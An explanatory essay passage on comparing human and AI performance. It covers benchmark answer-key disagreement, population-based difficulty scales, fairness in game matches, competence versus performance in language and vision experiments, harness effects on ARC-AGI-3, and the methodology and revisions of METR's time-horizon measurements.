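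The researchers took 30 items from each benchmark and recruited 117 members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid studies, paying them $15 an hour. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 0 to 100, rather than choosing one, and then rated their confidence in the same way. This produced 2,685 responses, or about ten per item. The researchers counted how often a response agreed with the benchmark's answer.

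Participants agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time on average across the nine benchmarks. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%, and was 72% or 73% on moral permissibility, irony, dark humour and reasoning about fantasy worlds. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was only 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For example, the key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

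When average agreement with the key is 70%, fewer than three in ten of its answers may be wrong. If ten people each have a 70% chance of agreeing with the key, at least six of them will agree with it on about 85% of items. The slider may also have lowered agreement, since people who would have picked "supportive" if forced to choose could leave it in the middle. Many people left it there, often while reporting high confidence, which suggests that they thought the true answer was a matter of degree. But neither point can explain a score below chance. On that benchmark, a model that matched the key perfectly would look superhuman at recognising support, even though it had only learned the views of whoever wrote the key.

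Ying and colleagues want benchmark makers to keep the full distribution of human answers and compare it with the distribution of a model's answers. This makes sense because they want to find out whether AI is human-like. They distinguish this from human-level, which means getting as many answers right as people do. A program can reach human level in mathematics by methods no person would use. They say their advice may not apply to tests like ARC-AGI or theorem proving, where answers can be correct or incorrect and a model gains nothing by copying human errors.

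### A scale for everybody

All these baselines describe at most a few hundred people. Romero and colleagues would like to use the whole world. They give each task a level that depends on p, the share of the world's population who would succeed at it:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, and each step up means that B times fewer people succeed. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do (p = 1%) is at level −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. There are separate scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and social understanding. An AI system would therefore get a profile, which might put it above nearly everybody on one scale and below most people on another. The scales would also outlast any one benchmark, because a new and harder test could use the same levels.

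Nobody has tested the world's population, so the researchers ask language models to estimate p. They start from questions with a known success rate. For one question from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula, and 19% got it right. The researchers give the model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and ask what percentage of randomly chosen people worldwide would succeed in 2025. The model has to allow for factors such as schooling, forgetting, age and health.

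This is the weak step, and Romero and colleagues tested it on a smaller scale. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test, which was already known. ICAR is a set of public reasoning puzzles, and TIMSS is an international survey of schoolchildren's mathematics and science. The correlation measures how well the estimates tracked question difficulty. The "unadjusted" rows use the subgroup's own rate as the estimate, without a language model.

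| Test | Estimate | Average error | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | Language models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| ICAR | Unadjusted | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | Language models | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| TIMSS | Unadjusted | 12.9 points | 0.83 |

On ICAR the language models reduced the error, though the subgroups already ranked the questions almost perfectly. On TIMSS they did harm. Three of the five had larger errors than the unadjusted rates, and all five were worse at telling which questions were hard. (The comparison is a little rough, because the unadjusted figures are averages over subgroups.)

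The failure on TIMSS varied by country. For one cluster of countries, including the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. For another it was about 0.02, so the estimates contained practically no information about which questions were harder. The second cluster includes Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, but also Singapore, Korea and Finland. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance from the models' training data. They may be right, but the method needs to produce estimates for people outside the first cluster, who make up most of the world's population.

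The real task is also harder than the test. Each subgroup in the test was part of the whole that the models had to estimate, and everyone in TIMSS was a schoolchild. Going from 15-year-olds in PISA to the world population means adding infants, pensioners and adults who never went to school.

The logarithm magnifies the effect of estimation errors on hard questions, which matter most for frontier AI. Suppose that 1% of people can do a task but the estimate is 4%, an error no larger than the average on ICAR. The level falls from 2 to 1.4. An error of 12 percentage points, typical of the better models on TIMSS, would lower it to 0.9, as if about one person in eight could do the task.

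The base, B, is also uncertain. Romero and colleagues used the estimates to calculate separate values of B for different abilities, and got about 32 for the volume of work in a task, 5.1 for knowledge and 1.26 for spatial reasoning. With these values, the formula puts a task that 1% of people can do at level 1.3 for volume and level 20 for spatial reasoning, although the scales' written descriptions run only from 0 to 5. The researchers propose moving some of the levels and finding harder spatial questions.

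They also acknowledge that "everybody" includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI system may reach the level of humanity as a whole more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only sets the units, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature, and that one can then place any group of people on the scale. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it doesn't help with the estimates of p.

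### Fairness in games

Games look like a cleaner way to compare people with machines, since both sides follow the same rules and one of them wins. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that no such contest can be completely fair. They list seven ways in which the sides can differ:

- what they perceive of the game
- which actions they can take, and how fast
- how much they have played
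- what recorded knowledge they can draw on, such as tables of chess openings
- how much computing power they have
- whether nerves and tiredness affect them
- what they know about the world in general

OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 could read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on them one by one. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in private matches in which it could see the whole map, apart from the areas that the game hides from both sides. Its developers then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. That was a single match, so the camera may not have been the reason. People have an advantage in prior knowledge. Someone who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid.

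Researchers could try to make the contest fairer by giving the person the machine's tools or by taking tools away from the machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it had tables of openings and could search through future positions, so perhaps Kasparov should have had the tables and some spare boards to try out moves. But a person allowed every tool the machine has could end up relaying the moves of an identical program. Taking tools away from the machine doesn't work either, because everything it does is calculation, and a critic can object to all of it. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human with a human past.

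Their argument is convincing against inferring human-level intelligence from a win at a game. It is much weaker against practical comparisons. Wei and colleagues call human baselines vital for users and policymakers who have to interpret AI test results, and these people seldom need the contest to be fair. A hospital considering software to read its scans wants to know whether the software or a human reader makes fewer mistakes, and what each costs. If the software never gets tired, that counts in its favour. Canaan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that imperfect contests still have value, that speed and access to information may be unfair in a game and very useful in a job, and that a "super-human" machine is no practical replacement for a worker if it costs several times as much.

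Such users do need to know what advantages each side had, and whether those would persist in their own work. They also need more than the average result. OpenAI's Dota program won 99.4% of its competitive games in four days of play against the public, but one team beat it ten times in a row. Those losses matter more than the overall win rate to anyone planning to rely on such a program against determined opponents.

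### Which side each fault favours

| Fault in the comparison | Whom it flatters |
|---|---|
| People answer questions outside their own field, or have little reason to try | Machine |
| People have too little time | Machine |
| The key contains answers that most people reject, and the machine has learned the key | Machine |
| The machine's vote or best setting stands against an average person | Machine |
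| People get credit if any of several teams succeeds, and the machine has one attempt | Human |
| The test keeps only questions that experts got right | Human |
| The test keeps only questions that earlier AI systems got wrong | Human |
| The machine loses marks for the format of its answer | Human |
| Few people or few questions | Either |

Strict format rules can lower a model's score by a surprising amount. Epoch AI explains that on GPQA Diamond, a model gets no credit for a right answer unless the answer is in exactly the required format. Some models therefore score below the 25% expected from random guessing. A person who circled the right option instead of ticking it would probably still get the mark.

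A single study can have some flaws that raise the human score and others that lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. In the FrontierMath competition, people got questions that suited their backgrounds, but they were short of experts and might have solved many more questions with more time. Epoch AI guessed that the right human baseline for the full benchmark was between 30% and 50%, and concluded that AI was not yet unambiguously superhuman on it. Epoch AI added in a footnote that AI very likely was already superhuman for anyone less interested in reasoning in particular.

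## Experiments that give people and machines the same conditions

A test score can be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what somebody knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in the 1960s. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a long, convoluted sentence may know the grammar but be unable to hold the whole sentence in memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

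Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should interpret machines' failures as carefully as psychologists interpret those of infants and animals. Babies who drop their toys may know that unsupported things fall but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured how long babies looked at objects. The babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

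Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a failure reflects a lack of ability. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Success can also mislead, since a student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost only to doubt their successes, while taking their failures as evidence of missing competence. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.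 This definition doesn't mention knowledge, which some people would credit only to humans. An auxiliary factor is anything about the test or its conditions that affects the score without being part of that capacity.

### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting a hallmark of human language.

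Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, used Italian sentences with one subject-verb pair nested inside another to test people and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads one word at a time. Earlier work on a similar English network had found that only two of its 1,300 units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. The researchers predicted that the outer pair would occupy these units, leaving none to track the inner pair. As predicted, the network did worse than random guessing on the inner verb when other words separated it from its subject. Italian speakers, who had to spot agreement errors, also found the inner pair harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

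A year later, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on English sentences. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb, so guessing would score 50%. When the inner subject stood next to its verb ("the man holds"), the error rate was close to zero. Adding three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", pushed all four models below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. The researchers concluded that the models had a shortcoming in recursive processing. They tested no people and relied on the Italian study for the contrast with humans.

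However, the people and the models had not worked under the same conditions. People had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the beginning of a sentence. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews an experiment in which Andrew Lampinen tried to correct this, using DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Lampinen put either two or eight example sentences at the start of the prompt. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every structure. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained fewer examples and less information than the instructions people had received.

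Two example sentences are very little to learn nested agreement from, and if they count as teaching the models grammar, so do the longer instructions for people. A better objection to the experiment is that Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt. Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 would have passed with the same help, but it does show that the conclusion about transformers, the type of network both models use, was premature.

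All these results are now out of date as findings about AI. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything in a long text, while people rely on limited memory. Linguists have long excused people's trouble with deeply nested sentences because of this memory limit. It would be odd to allow people that excuse without even considering one for machines.

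Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't always remove the difference between their scores. In another experiment that Lappin describes, five models wrote stories about sequences of film images, using the instructions that people had received. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With a longer prompt that pushed the writers to attend to every image, people scored 0.48 and the best models 0.46. But on a version of the measure that penalises uneven results, people stayed at 0.37 while the best model rose only from 0.32 to 0.33.

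### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers can test whether a language model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" in two ways. They can ask it which sentence is better, or they can calculate the probability it assigns to each and check whether the grammatical sentence is more probable. To answer the question, the model has to interpret it, compare the sentences and connect its choice with the right label, none of which the calculation requires.

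Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' answers to questions about language were generally a worse guide to what they knew than the probabilities they assigned to text. They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question can't establish that a model lacks the grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the extra demands of answering a question hurt weaker models' performance more, just as extra task demands hurt younger children's more.

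One of their tests used 650 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical version. They had the models choose between the sentences twice, once in each order, in case a model favoured "1" or "2". They also compared having models write an answer with having them choose one. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right price for the coat is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. In the easier version, where the model chooses, it passes if it gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3.

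Across grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, the more demanding method produced lower scores. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Hu and Frank used open models such as Meta's Llama 2, which are now long out of date, but the pattern matters for measuring progress. Suppose a small model has the ability to get 70% of a test right but loses 30 points to an awkward question format, while its larger successor has the ability to get 90% and loses only 5. They will score 40% and 85%, a gain of 45 points, although ability rose by only 20. An auxiliary factor can therefore exaggerate both the early model's shortfall and the speed of later progress.

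A model can pass the less demanding test and still rarely produce the correct answer. Suppose it gives the correct answer, $1.50, a probability of 2% and $3 a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over other answers. It would pass the forced choice but write $1.50 only about once in fifty attempts. Hu and Frank reasonably regard the less demanding test as a purer measure of the underlying capacity, but passing it doesn't show that a model is reliable enough to use for calculations. Similarly, explaining a grammatical judgement is an auxiliary demand if the question is whether a model tracks agreement, but it is part of the job if the model is going to teach English.

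Outsiders often can't run the cleaner test because, as Hu and Levy point out, companies that offer their models only through a closed interface limit access to the probabilities.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies that centres on the same distinction. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues showed that language models could match or beat the average person on several new sets of analogy problems. In one type of problem, the solver sees ABC change to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

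A model could be good at letter-string analogies only because the ordinary alphabet is familiar from its training text. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tested models on a shuffled alphabet. If the new order starts F, T, A, Q, M, and FTA changes to FTM, the last letter has moved two places, and the solver has to make the same change to letters from elsewhere in the list. The models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

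Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the models had succeeded without being competent, while Webb and colleagues suspected that competent models had failed because they counted badly.

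More puzzles of the same kind won't settle this, but researchers could test counting alone by asking a model which letter comes two places after A in the new order. Suppose it gets this right 80% of the time. If each puzzle requires it to count once to find the rule and once to apply it, and the errors are independent, it should solve about 64% of the puzzles. A score near 64% would support Webb's explanation, but a score of 30% would mean that counting was not the main problem.

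A second experiment would give the model a tool that reports the position of any letter and the letter at any position, but doesn't look for the rule. If the model then scored as well as it did with the ordinary alphabet, the earlier drop would be no evidence against analogical ability. If most of the drop remained, Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation would be much stronger. Researchers could also hide the alphabet from people after one look, to see how much the printed list helps them.

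These experiments would have to use the original models. If a current model solved every shuffled puzzle, we would know that such systems can now do it, but not whether the models of 2023 lacked the ability or just couldn't count.

### Two ways of holding machines to human standards

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without a good reason. The opposite mistake, anthropomorphic bias, is crediting models with human abilities without sufficient evidence. They worry that researchers trying to avoid anthropomorphic bias have slipped into anthropocentric bias, which they say takes two forms.

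Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability. The grammar experiments show how an awkward task can cause a failure. Too little computation is another possible cause. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation a variable number of times before it produces a word. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few rounds, the model favoured "jars", but with more rounds the same model, given the same question, switched to the correct "glow sticks".

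Different processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic that makes 9 o'clock plus 5 hours equal 2 o'clock. At one stage of training, the network already contained a general method for adding, but it still did poorly on new sums because memorised answers interfered with that method. Its scores on new sums improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

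The other form of the bias is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a success because the machine did not reach it in the human way. Millière and Rathkopf compare a giant table of memorised sums with an unfamiliar but general method of addition. The general method counts as competence, however strange it looks to us, but the table doesn't, because it is useless for any sum it doesn't contain. By this standard, Chinchilla's success with nested sentences shouldn't count for less just because the model has a better memory than we do.

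People can also set the human standard too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) observes that critics are very sceptical of machines' scores but pay little attention to how researchers select and score the human participants. Buckner calls the resulting bias anthropofabulation, the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own.

### Fairer tests of vision

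Research on image recognition has gone furthest in equalising the conditions. Firestone describes three ways to do it. The first is to give the machine a human limitation. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the picture on a screen with limited eyesight. Changes too faint for people to see can make a network label a cat as a dog, and some researchers took this as proof that networks process images in a completely different way from people. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled the networks gave the cat doglike features. People who saw these pictures briefly also called the cat a dog.

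The second approach is to give people a machine's limitation. Some networks confidently label meaningless-looking patterns as crossword puzzles or bagels, but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot answer "grey stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the participants picked the network's answer more often than chance.

The third approach is to give each side the version of the task that suits it. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. People's recognition rate fell by 71 percentage points between the smallest recognisable piece and the next one down. Machines' scores fell by only 14 points on the same pieces, which the researchers took as a sign that human vision uses processes machines lack. However, the researchers found these pieces by searching for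 the point at which people fail, so only people's scores were guaranteed to drop.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with a neural network choosing the pieces. The probability the network gave to the right answer then fell by 99 percentage points on average. People and the network needed different parts of the picture, but both had a sharp threshold.

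The five checks in the title are:

- Isolate the property of interest from the many other differences between people and machines.
- Match the conditions as closely as possible, and report the differences that remain.
- Don't assume that a mechanism is necessary for a task because it is sufficient.
- Test whether a result holds for other tasks and images.
- Watch for the human habit of seeing our own methods everywhere.

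Funke and colleagues showed how much the last two matter in their own experiment. They gave people and a network images of black lines, some of which contained a closed outline. People identified these 88.4% of the time and the network 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, which suggests that it had not learned what a closed outline is. People still scored 90.5% on white lines.

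The researchers then trained another network that could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels from images of 256 by 256. It still got close to 90%, although no patch that small could show whether a large outline was closed. Open outlines often had a short line with a loose end, and the distracting lines in the training images were all longer, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open outline. The first network did well on images without this clue, so it wasn't relying on it, but its method remained unknown. By the standard in Millière and Rathkopf's addition example, the first network's problem was that it failed on simple variations, not that it worked differently from humans.

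### When an excuse counts

All this seems to let a machine's defenders excuse any failure. They can blame the prompt, then say the model needed more time if it fails with a better prompt, and then say it needed a tool if it still fails.

Excuses for a model's failure are acceptable only if they could be proved wrong. Anyone who says that a model has an ability but something else got in the way is predicting that it will succeed once that obstacle is gone. If researchers remove the obstacle and the model still fails, the excuse was wrong, and the next one deserves more skepticism. When the chimpanzee Nim still hadn't learned grammar after researchers replaced speech with signing, it became much more reasonable to think that he couldn't.

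Help that removes an obstacle must not also supply the ability being tested. Researchers can check this by giving the same help to a system that certainly lacks the ability. If a program with no grasp of English grammar also passed after seeing eight example sentences, its success would come from the examples.

It also matters whether researchers change the conditions or the machine. Firestone describes networks that classified images by texture and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on images whose texture didn't help identify the object, the networks learned to use shape. Firestone presents this as a better match between task and machine. But the new training changed the networks, so the result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, not that the original ones could already do so.

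A dispute about recognising sameness depends on whether people and machines were tested under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to tell whether two shapes were the same, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone found no adequate excuse for the networks' failure and concluded that the difference between people and networks was probably deep.

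Funke and colleagues then got high accuracy on all the problems of this kind in the original test, using 28,000 images. Kim's networks had at most six layers, while Funke's was much deeper and had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The result refutes the broad claim that feed-forward networks, in which information flows in only one direction, can't learn sameness, but it doesn't show that Kim's small networks had an ability that went undetected.

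In a note, Firestone describes the solution as inefficient brute force, and 28,000 examples is a lot more than six. With only 1,000 images, the deeper network still found sameness harder than spatial relations. But Funke and colleagues reply that people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience, so we don't know how many examples a person would need from scratch. For anyone following progress, the more useful lesson is that a limit of nine small networks was far from being a limit of the whole approach.

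### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Current systems raise the same questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it keep only its own notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features.

The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference must come from the harness or from how the model works with it. One would expect this difference if poor memory had been holding Astra back. Astra was able to master these games despite its 62.7% score.

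A weaker model in the harness with OpenAI's memory features would be a useful control. If it also scored close to 100%, the harness would account for most of the score.

Memory is less clearly an auxiliary factor here. Forgetting rules between moves is an irrelevant handicap if the test is about working them out, but if it is about learning from experience, deciding what to write down is arguably part of the skill. Researchers could measure this handicap by imposing it on people in a relay, with a different person making each move and knowing only what the previous players had put in their notes. If these teams did far worse than single players, that would show that relying on notes limits anyone's performance, whereas if they did nearly as well, Astra's lower score would show a real weakness in choosing what to record.

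The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because ARC Prize tests them all with the same standard harness. It is also the right score to compare with earlier results from that harness. Adding 99.9% to those results would credit the model with an improvement that came from the software around it. Even the same harness may suit some models better than others, so a ranking based on it partly reflects how well models keep notes.

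Harnesses also improve, though, and a measure of how capable whole systems have become should include that improvement. The trajectory should then include the 99.9%, along with earlier models' scores with the best harness available to them. A safety researcher who wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model should also use the 99.9%, since such a user would not stick to the weaker harness.

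On games like these, a company that uses OpenAI's memory features can expect results closer to the higher figure, while one that connects Astra to its own simple note-taking program can expect results closer to the lower figure.

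## Measurements of AI capability over time

Tracking AI progress over years requires comparable scores, but most benchmarks become too easy too soon to provide them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was writing complex programs by 2025. METR solved this problem by combining three sets of tasks and placing them on one scale, the time a skilled person needs. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest set consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

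The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### From pass marks to hours

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

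Each AI system then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Systems fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

p is the chance of success, and t is the time a human takes to do the task. Fitting the curve to each system gives its h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply p falls with each doubling of t.

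Take a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.7 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be almost two doublings shorter than an hour. The 80% horizon is therefore 60/2^1.98, or about 15 minutes. By the same curve, the system would complete a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.7 per doubling into about 1.0.)

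Real slopes can be shallower. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The 50% horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work alone. When the systems succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

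METR then plots each system's horizon against its release date. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.41 doublings, or one about every 113 days.

The two estimates are much less precise than this calculation suggests. Their 95% intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes and from 170 to 729 minutes. An increase from 106 to 170 minutes would imply a doubling time of about 400 days, while an increase from 32 to 729 minutes would imply about 60 days. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because both systems faced the same tasks and any oddity in those tasks would probably shift both estimates in the same direction. But it is a good reason to fit a trend to many systems, as METR does, rather than rely heavily on any pair.

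### The people under the trend

A time horizon measures AI progress against the time people take to do the same tasks, so it depends on a human baseline even though it appears to avoid arguments about what counts as human level. If different people had done the tasks, the same AI systems would have had different horizons, even with the same passes and fails.

Some errors in the baseline don't affect the trend. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background that someone doing the job would have. It compares them to new hires or freelancers.

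Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, and the longest tasks have the weakest human data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measured times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have lengths based on measured human times.

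METR found that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths probably rank that high partly because somebody guessed too high, which inflates the time horizons of the systems that complete them. A rough correction for this noise lowers the 50% horizons of frontier systems by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

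If the correction lowers the figure for Opus 4.5 by 30% and leaves the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged, the rise is from 60 to 224 minutes, and the doubling time is 144 days instead of 113. This would change a forecast for 2030 a good deal, but there would still be growth.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a tiny, biased sample of people much like its own staff. Most of the contractors did attend one of the world's top hundred universities. This makes it hard to say whose hours the chart measures, but it would distort the estimated doubling time only if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

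His complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. The tasks have to be ones a program can mark, few penalize mistakes, and none involves dealing with other agents. METR acknowledges all of this, and it found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. The gap may be large. Naam estimates from company data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI is 16 minutes. A trend on tidy tasks can be genuine and still be a poor guide to how soon the same systems will manage messy ones.

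### Revisions to the series

METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which changed the horizons of systems that had not changed at all. These are its figures for both suites, all from before the correction of March 2026:

| System | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
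| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the enlarged suite, the older system's estimated horizon fell and those of the newer systems rose, so progress looked faster. On the original suite, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, or every 109 days since 2024. On the enlarged suite, they had doubled every 131 and 89 days over the same periods. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

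On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fitting program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the strongest systems' horizons were too long, while weak systems' horizons tended to be too short. The correction cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 dates from after the correction, as do the round numbers that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR's chart in April 2026: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Comparing the new value for Opus 4.6 with the old 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 understates the difference between them, because the older figure is somewhat too high.

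In a January note, METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, but also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. The revisions changed estimates for individual systems by as much as 57%, but every version of the chart shows horizons rising from minutes to hours.

### When the long tasks run out

To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system fails. None of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and by February 2026 METR (2026) was calling even the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its progress report. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite could do little to limit the upper end of its estimated range. Lee gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

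In this region, including or excluding a few tasks can change a system's horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left them out, most systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came from a handful of research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and the previous Opus had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems, so the scores may well be fair.

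Another of METR's checks showed that a system can lower its estimated 50% horizon by doing better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. If it had passed all of them, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit failures on trivial tasks only by becoming shallower everywhere. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to correct it. The 80% horizon would have risen, as expected, nearly doubling to over two hours.

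METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Some readers thought Mythos had exceeded what the chart could measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was still plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. Naam's figure for the 80% horizon supports him, since it is 4 hours, well within the range the task suite can measure. However, the 80% horizon is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the choice of curve. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A 99% horizon would need many more very short tasks, and would be even more sensitive to a few broken ones.

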